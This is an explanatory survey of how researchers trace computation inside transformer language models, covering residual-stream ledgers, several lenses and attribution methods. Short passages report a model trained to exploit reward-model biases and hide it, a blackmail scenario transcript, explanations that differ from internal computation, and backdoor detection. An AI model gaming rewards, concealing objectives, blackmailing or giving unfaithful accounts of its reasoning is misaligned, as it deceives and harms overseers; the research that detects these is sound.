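# Tracing computation inside transformer language models across model families

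## What does it mean to trace how a model produces a token?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most such models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numerical parameters, and nobody specifies the computation they carry out.

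Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a model's computation by examining its internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. Tracing is the part of the field that starts from a particular output. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a system for automating tracing, describes the goal as identifying which internal components contributed to that output. A trace is any account of which intermediate computations led to a given token.

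*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same word, so we can only tell which happened by examining the intermediate computation.

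### From prompt to token

The steps below describe a decoder-only transformer, the design of GPT, Llama and most other current language models. In this design, each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full set of formulas.

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, about ten in the Dallas case. The splits depend on the tokeniser's vocabulary and don't always match whole words. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

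The model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both compute an output from the current vector and add it to that vector.

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the only components that carry information from one position to another. For the current position *i*, a head computes a "query" vector, and for each position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a "key" vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after scaling and a softmax (a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers summing to one), give the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position *i*:

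$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and $W_{OV}$ is a head-specific matrix that determines what the head copies from that vector. Different parameters determine which positions the head copies from. In the Dallas prompt, the last token is "is", whose embedding contains no information about Texas. Some attention head must have brought any information about Dallas that the model uses at that position.

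The MLP transforms the vector at each position independently. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The resulting values are the activations of the MLP's neurons. An output matrix then maps them back to *d* dimensions, so the MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times that neuron's fixed output vector.

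The model normalises the residual vector before each block and once more at the end to keep its scale under control. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods also apply learned weights to each coordinate.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program running the model then picks a token, typically by sampling from the distribution or taking the most probable token (*Failure by Interference*, 2025), appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. A trace explains the logits but not the random draw used in sampling, which happens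 after the model's computation.

### A ledger for one prediction

Since every block only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at a position is the embedding plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{(l)} + m^{(l)} \right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer *l*. Most tracing methods rest on this identity. The framework that made it the usual starting point comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from Anthropic that treats the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate. Its authors say that most of the mathematics was already known, and that their contribution lay in using it to take models apart. They did so only for toy models with at most two layers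 and no MLPs, but the sum holds at any depth.

The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so it can act on each term of the sum separately, and each component gets its own share of every logit. Raw logits are awkward to interpret, however, because adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. Researchers therefore usually work with a logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus that of another. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out why this is a natural quantity. Write *z* for the normalised final vector, $u_t$ for the column of the unembedding matrix belonging to token *t*, and *C* for the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Then log P(*t*) = *z*·$u_t$ − *C*, and *C* is the same for every token, so it cancels:

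$$\log P(t) - \log P(s) = z \cdot (u_t - u_s)$$

The logit difference is thus the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is linear in *z*.

The second token determines what the trace can show. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of subject-verb agreement, compares "has" with "have", which isolates grammatical number. For the Dallas prompt, subtracting the logit of "Sacramento" from the logit of "Austin" would isolate the choice of state, because a component that raises the logits of all state capitals equally doesn't change the difference.

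Normalisation is the one obstacle to cleanly separating each term's contribution, because the model divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually record that number during the actual run and treat it as a constant, so each term of the sum is rescaled by the same amount. They can then multiply the rest of the normalisation into neighbouring matrices, as Elhage and colleagues explain.

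With the normalisation held fixed in this way, a two-layer model might give the following ledger for "Austin" minus "Sacramento". The figures are invented.

| Term | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MLP, layer 1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

A total of 3.5 means that the model gives "Austin" about 33 times the probability of "Sacramento", since $e^{3.5}$ is about 33.

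The running totals describe the state of the prediction at each depth. After layer 1 the vector favours "Austin" by a factor of only about 1.5, and most of the preference appears in layer 2. The single entries describe what each component added. They show that the first MLP pushed towards "Sacramento", which can't be seen from the total of 0.4 at the end of layer 1. The logit lens corresponds to the running totals, and direct logit attribution to the single entries. In practice the logit lens normalises each partial sum afresh instead of reusing the final divisor, so its values would differ in size from the running totals here.

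Any line can be split further. An attention entry splits into heads, and each head's share splits by source position, so part of the 1.1 might come from the token "Dallas". An MLP entry splits into thousands of neurons.

The ledger leaves out any effect that passes through a later component. The first attention block's entry of 0.5 covers only its direct contribution, but its output is also part of the input to both MLPs and the second attention block. If the second MLP produces its 2.0 only because the first attention block supplied the information about Dallas, then deleting that block would remove about 2.5, five times its entry. A component could have an entry of zero and still be indispensable. Deleting a component would also change the divisor, which the ledger holds constant.

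### The model as a graph

Researchers track indirect effects by treating the model as a directed graph without cycles. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, the nodes are model components and the edges are the representations that pass between them. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so every earlier node has an edge to every later one. The two-layer example, with its embedding, four blocks and output, has six nodes and 15 edges at a single position, and 16 routes from the embedding to the output. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks and $2^{64}$ routes.

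Elhage and colleagues showed that the logits of an attention-only model are exactly a sum over routes through the model when the attention weights are frozen. The most direct route runs from the embedding straight to the unembedding. It can affect only predictions that depend on the current token alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This exact decomposition doesn't hold for models with MLPs, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not generally the sum of its values on the individual terms.

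A graph with that many routes is too large to read, so researchers have to discard most of it when they trace a computation. They keep a circuit, a small subgraph thought to be responsible for the behaviour in question. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of research. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts, and others follow the computation for one prompt. The circuit for completing sentences about state capitals may differ from the circuit that produces "Austin" for this one prompt, so evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other.

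The result also depends on what counts as a node. The coarsest common choice is the component, meaning an attention head or a whole MLP. The architecture defines the components, so finding them takes no further training, but a result such as "MLP 2 contributed 2.0" is little help in understanding what MLP 2 computed.

Neurons are a finer unit of analysis, and it makes sense to study them individually because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over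 many of them.

That problem led researchers to use features, which are directions in the model's activations that are each meant to represent one concept. They usually find these by training a second network. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs with one that had 30 million features. These features are much easier to label than neurons, and they include groups for "Texas" and "say a capital". But the replacement reproduces the original only approximately, so the graph needs extra "error" nodes to account for the difference. The more recent *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides up the model's parameters instead of its activations and traces how the resulting subcomponents affect each other on single prompts.

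### Four kinds of trace

The methods in use fall into four groups, according to what they produce.

- A readout translates the vector at an intermediate layer into vocabulary tokens, as lenses do, and so reports what the model would predict if it stopped there.
- An attribution assigns each input token, component, neuron or feature a number for its contribution to the output, like the single entries in the ledger.
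- An intervention changes an internal value, for instance by patching in the value from another prompt, and measures how the output responds.
- A graph of features or neurons shows, usually for one prompt, which units were active and how strongly each affected the others and the output.

These methods support claims of different strength. Readouts and attributions are calculations on a run that has already happened, and the deletion example above shows how far an attribution can fall short of the effect of removing something. An intervention tests that effect directly, but it puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and use interventions to test them. Their graph for the Dallas prompt contained a path through "Texas" features and a more direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features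 and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step matters to this answer, but it does not measure how much the shortcut contributes.

### Model families and open weights

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe and differ mainly in size. Chlenski and colleagues, for example, studied Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family comes close to isolating the effect of size. Models from different families differ in training data, tokeniser and architectural details at the same time, such as the form of the attention block or whether each layer has one MLP or selects from many.

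Most of the methods above also require access that only some developers grant. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters are free to download and adapt. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines them similarly, focusing on the trained weights and their use in local deployments. Neither definition requires the developer to publish the training data. Researchers who have the weights on their own machine can record every intermediate vector, change any of them and rerun the model.

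A closed model is available only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for a handful of the most likely tokens. If both tokens are on that list, a user can calculate the ledger's total of 3.5 from the equation for the logit difference, but not the five entries that add up to it. According to Chlenski and colleagues, users of the Claude and GPT-5 families cannot get even the log-probabilities. Anthropic's own staff could make the Dallas trace because they had access to the model's internals.

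### Traces and written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text by the same procedure as the rest of its output, and nothing in that procedure forces the text to describe the computation that produced the answer, so the text is not itself a trace. The written steps can still strongly affect later tokens, because attention heads can copy information from them.

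Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes a simple example of a model's explanation differing from its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 through parallel paths, one approximating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. In another case, the model wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no internal sign of the calculation. This finding is less certain than the addition example, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may have missed the calculation. For the square root of 0.64, they did find features for the intermediate step that the model had written down.

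Researchers have since tried to make this comparison systematic. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds attribution graphs for selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and uses them to look for places where the text doesn't match the internal computation.

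## What can be read from a model's intermediate layers?

A model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has probably first computed which animal is meant, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If so, some residual-stream vector between the embedding and the last layer should contain that information. A lens maps such a vector to a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, so a person can find "spider" without having chosen to test for it. Every lens skips the layers after the chosen one, and the main lenses differ in what they substitute for those layers.

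### Leaving out the later layers

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and applies the two operations that the model itself applies only after the last layer, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens shows the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing to the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), a walk-through published on Hugging Face, applies it to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around the middle of the model, the top tokens are loose continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

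The logit lens needs no fitting, but it assumes that a concept at layer $\ell$ already lies along the direction it will have at the output. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding, and that everything before them can rotate, amplify and mix the information. A nonsensical readout at an early layer may therefore mean that the vector contains nothing that corresponds to a word, or that the lens is reading it in the wrong coordinates.

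### Training a map for each layer

The tuned lens is an attempt to correct the coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens often brittle (on some model families it fails altogether) and inserted a trained affine map, meaning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, before the final steps:

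$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, keeping the model's own parameters frozen, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and less biased than the logit lens.

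A map trained to predict the model's final output, such as a tuned lens, can score well by guessing the answer from early signals that correlate with it, whether or not the model has computed that answer yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated middle step is Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but ranked lower.

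Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the model the trained matrix was close to the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens at those depths came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A better prediction score there is therefore very little evidence about what the vector contains. Gurnee and colleagues developed a rival lens, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. It also doesn't affect the use for which Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens, which was the best predictor of the model's output at every depth even in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

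### Replacing the later layers with their average effect

Gurnee and colleagues' own proposal, published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers obtain the matrix by measuring the model instead of training on its outputs. Suppose someone nudges the intermediate vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at position *t*. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at *t* and, through attention, at later positions. For a small enough nudge the relationship is linear, and the matrix that describes it is the Jacobian. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which coordinate *i* of the final vector changes with coordinate *j* of the intermediate one. Write $D_{t \to t'}$ for the Jacobian that links the intermediate vector at position $t$ to the final vector at position $t'$. The lens uses the average of these matrices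 over many prompts and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\; D_{t \to t'}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

At a single position, the final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus the outputs of all later blocks, so its derivative with respect to $h_\ell$ is the identity matrix plus the derivative of those outputs. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix.

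The computation goes as follows.

1. Run the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles its pretraining data, and store the vectors at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate *i* of the final vector and add up its values over all positions in a sequence. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, then gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every stored number. A vector at position *t* can't affect earlier positions, so the derivative automatically covers *t* and everything after it.
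3. Average the derivatives over the positions *t*. This gives row *i* of the matrix for that sequence, at every layer at once.
4. Repeat for each of the *d* coordinates, and average the resulting matrices over all the sequences.

Step 2 sums over the later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If the average runs over all pairs of positions in sequences of equal length, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the released code also skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, where activations have unusual statistics. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivative of the second-to-last layer's vector, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

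Fitting the J-lens takes *d* backward passes per sequence, but it only has to be done once per model, and each readout afterwards takes one matrix multiplication. Far fewer than 1,000 sequences are enough. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on ten sequences beat both other lenses.

The lens uses a Jacobian averaged over many contexts because the Jacobian for a single prompt, though a more accurate description of what the model does there, mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use it makes of that concept in the prompt. In an invented example, strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in most contexts, and raises the logit of "eight" by 3 in the one context in a thousand that asks about legs. On the leg prompt, the Jacobian points mainly to "eight". The average is about 1 for "spider" and 0.003 for "eight", so the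 lens shows mainly the concept rather than its consequence in a particular prompt.

Averaging over later positions also helps detect words that a model has retrieved but is unlikely to output next. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it would be a very odd next word but a likely one soon afterwards. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, gives this example. It also notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's measurements, so most of the measured gain comes from later positions. These positions are apparently not much later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the averaged Jacobian mathematically and concludes that it resolves into predictions over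 short horizons, concentrated on a few concepts.

The reviewer also suggests why a derivative should work better than a trained map. A trained map predicts which final vectors usually accompany an intermediate vector, so its output includes everything that later layers typically compute from that intermediate vector. The derivative describes what would change if the concept were very slightly stronger. A change that small doesn't trigger further computation, so the readout stays closer to what is in the vector now.

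### Noise, then concepts, then the next token

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude models by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens produces mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, its top tokens tend to name concepts related to the task, and the same concept often stays on top across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the token the model is about to produce.

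In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the vector at the token "ook" in "crookedly". Through successive layers, the top tokens went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and finally to "edly", the rest of the word. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ranked "21" first at around layer 71, then "42" about eight layers later, and the answer, "49", only in the final layers.

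Individual prompts can be picked to favor a method, so a systematic comparison is stronger evidence. The researchers assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output, and measured how often each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and substantial on foreign-language prompts, order of operations, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and the unnamed ideas, where the researchers read the vector just before a line break or a full stop and predicting the next token doesn't help identify the concept. All the concepts were single tokens chosen in advance, so the scores are probably higher than someone exploring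 an unfamiliar prompt should expect.

The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual next token through most of the network, so it is the wrong tool for finding the depth at which the output becomes predictable.

One test of the extra sensitivity used a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the reward model, the scoring system used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. At the start of the model's responses, even to "What is 17 times 23?", the J-lens's top 25 tokens included "reward" and "bias". The logit lens found neither word in the same model, and the J-lens never listed them for a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and most of the other tokens were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

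### Does the model use what the lens shows?

A concept can be readable from a vector even if no later layer uses it. To test whether later layers use a concept, Gurnee and colleagues changed it and observed the effect on the model's answer. The J-lens makes such changes straightforward because it assigns each token a direction at each layer, which is the token's row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Apart from the rescaling done by the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its direction with the activation (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026).

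To swap "spider" for "ant", put the two directions into the columns of a matrix *V* and compute the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Then exchange the two coordinates and put them back:

$$h_{\text{swapped}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

If the activation had coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", it now has 0.5 for "spider" and 5 for "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions doesn't change.

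With this swap at every token position, Sonnet 4.5's top answer to the question about the web-spinning animal changed from "8" to "6". In a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light".

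On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the answer matching the replacement rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens worked substantially less often.

These swaps might also have succeeded because the direction for "France" overlaps with the direction for "Paris", so that swapping the country swaps part of the answer. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model first identifies the country and then uses it. The invited reviewer finds this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in a replication on an open model.

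In a more demanding experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unstated concept without using any lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into a sum of at most 25 J-lens directions with non-negative weights, and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance.

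| What the researchers swapped, over 90 two-step prompts | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The raw J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

So a small part of the activation accounts for most of its effect on these questions, and most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-lens directions in later layers.

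The swap does not always work, though. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts that asked for different facts about the original concept. It produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked badly. Failures were more common where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, which suggests that a weak readout is poor evidence about what the model is computing with.

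A strong readout can also mislead, because the model may not be using the representation it shows for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation remained fluent Spanish. The model evidently relied on a different representation of the language to continue the text.

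Information can be present even when the readout is empty. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some estimate of line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

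The researchers found the same division when they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model still classified sentiment and extracted answers from a passage about as well as before. The J-lens is therefore most informative about the intermediate results of multi-step reasoning, and may show little or nothing about routine processing.

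### What a ranked list of tokens leaves out

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept without a single-token name appears in pieces, if at all. Photosynthesis, for example, appears as "phot". In a transcript where Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive, the lens shows "black", and a reader has to guess that this means blackmail.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The word's direction is the average activation at the end of those passages minus the average for all other words, corrected for correlations between coordinates. On 126 multi-step prompts whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, this lens performed about equally well at every length, while the J-lens got sharply worse as the words got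 longer. But the template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and because it relies on correlations, it sometimes gives the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

A list also doesn't show how its items relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model has connected the number to the animal, or only that all three concepts are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some lists are unintelligible, even in the middle layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or real content that they failed to recognise.

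The invited reviewer considers the averaged Jacobian a crude estimate that will miss some concepts and produce many false positives. These errors probably matter more in interventions than in readouts, because removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept in place, and pushing harder along it adds the error to the activation. The reviewer still accepts that models store intermediate results in this form and that the J-lens finds them better than the logit lens does, and recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses. The reviewer adds that even a correct readout identifies a variable but not the computation that produced it.

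How well the J-lens works may also depend on the model's size. The blog post *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on GPT-2 small, in which the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. Refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made hardly any difference.

### Is there anything to read in the early layers?

The noise in the first third of the model could have two causes. The early layers may not contain concepts in a form close to words, or they may contain them in a form that the J-lens can't read because it has to approximate so many layers. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open.

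*R-Lens* presents evidence for the second explanation. Its authors suspected that errors build up as the gradient travels back through the network, so they kept the J-lens's formula and changed the backward pass, using three rules from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

- They treat the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, the same simplification that the ledger uses.
- They treat the MLP's nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, namely the factor by which it scaled that particular input.
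- Many current MLPs multiply two intermediate vectors together. An ordinary gradient counts the product in full through both, so the R-lens gives each of them half.

The R-lens matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives, but it takes about the same amount of computation. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens found it in layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked "Italy" below 1,000th at that depth. Over the whole evaluation, the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

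Readouts like these might show only that "sushi" is associated with Japan, not that the model uses the country so early. *R-Lens* therefore tested the effect of removing each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This also held when the direction was removed only in the first half of the layers, except in two smaller models. These results are good evidence that the J-lens misses usable content. They don't settle how early that content begins, because the first half includes some of the middle layers where the J-lens already works. The improvement also doesn't extend to every task, since *U-Space* (2026), which studies how uncertainty arises in language models, compared the R-lens with the J-lens on a Qwen3.5 model and found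 no gain in the early layers.

The J++ lens deals with the averaging itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, observe that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which the J-lens weights equally with all the others. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters of similar vectors, eight of them according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, and average the Jacobians within each cluster separately. The final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight:

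$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

They choose the weights so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions, which in practice mostly discards the clusters with poor readouts. They also use the R-lens's backward pass and filter out tokens that appear repeatedly for no apparent reason. The resulting lens is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

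This makes the J++ lens less independent than the J-lens, which is fitted without examples of what it should find. The J++ lens therefore needs to be tested on a problem unrelated to its practice questions. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, in versions of Qwen3.5-4B that they had altered themselves. They applied the lenses to the difference in weights between the altered model and the original. The J++ lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and placed such a word in the top ten in 11 of them. The results were mixed when they decoded differences in activations instead.

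### Descriptions in sentences

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a ranked list. One model, the verbaliser, writes the description, and a second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from it. The description can express names of any length and relations between concepts, but it takes much more compute to produce than a lens readout.

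Gurnee and colleagues warn that, because the two models train together, the verbaliser can learn to include details with no basis in the activation, and the reconstructor can learn to use them anyway. A fluent but unfounded sentence is harder to recognise as an error than a nonsensical list of tokens. They built an intermediate design, the "oracle lens", which trains its reconstructor first and then freezes it. On the blackmail transcript, it produced phrases such as "expose his affair and" where the J-lens had only "black". They expect fewer invented details from the oracle lens, but it rebuilds activations considerably less accurately than a natural language autoencoder. On average, it accounts for 31% of their variance after rescaling.

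## Which components and input tokens contributed to an output?

A lens shows what a vector contains at some depth, but not which component put it there or which part of the prompt it came from. Researchers use attribution methods to find out. These methods need only values recorded in ordinary runs of the model, so they take much less compute than interventions.

### Direct logit attribution

The simplest method, direct logit attribution, gives the single entries of the ledger in the first section. If component *i* adds the vector $o_i$ to the residual stream at the final position, its contribution to the logit difference between tokens *t* and *s* is

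$$c_i = \frac{o_i \cdot (u_t - u_s)}{f(h)}$$

where $u_t$ and $u_s$ are the tokens' unembedding vectors and $f(h)$ is the divisor that the final normalisation used in that run.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used this method to study sign errors in mathematics. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B computed every product and sum in a 4×4 determinant correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83. Agarwal et al. replayed such solutions from five models up to the sign and projected each MLP's output on the direction separating "+" from "−". In most of the models, a few layers near the end contributed most of the total along this direction. In Phi-4, many late layers contributed about equally.

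When Llama-3.3-70B wrote a sign in a determinant, its last layer pushed towards that sign, by about 3 logits when the sign was a plus. Layer 75 of Qwen pushed towards the minus whether the model wrote a plus or a minus. But these numbers don't show how easily someone could change the sign. Subtracting a single direction from the residual stream reversed almost none of the errors in Phi-4 but up to 93% in the other four models.

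Researchers can also split each head's contribution by source token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does this for prompts whose completion is a fact about a subject. Some heads, which it calls "mixed", attend both to the subject and to the words that specify which fact is needed, and the split separates the contributions from these two sources.

Such scores may be circular, because removing a head that writes in the direction of the answer lowers the answer's logit whether or not the head retrieved anything. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tests this on questions whose answer depends on one passage in a long text. In most of the six models, neutralising 50 heads that contributed strongly to the correct answer from that passage brought answer quality close to zero. Neutralising heads that contributed strongly from elsewhere in the text did no harm,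 so the source of a contribution matters as well as its size.

### What direct attribution misses

The entries omit a component's effects through later components. This also affects the split by source token, because by the later layers a position contains information that heads have moved there from other positions. A contribution attributed to the position of "is" might have originated in "Dallas". *Summing Up the Facts* warns that the split may mislead on longer prompts for this reason.

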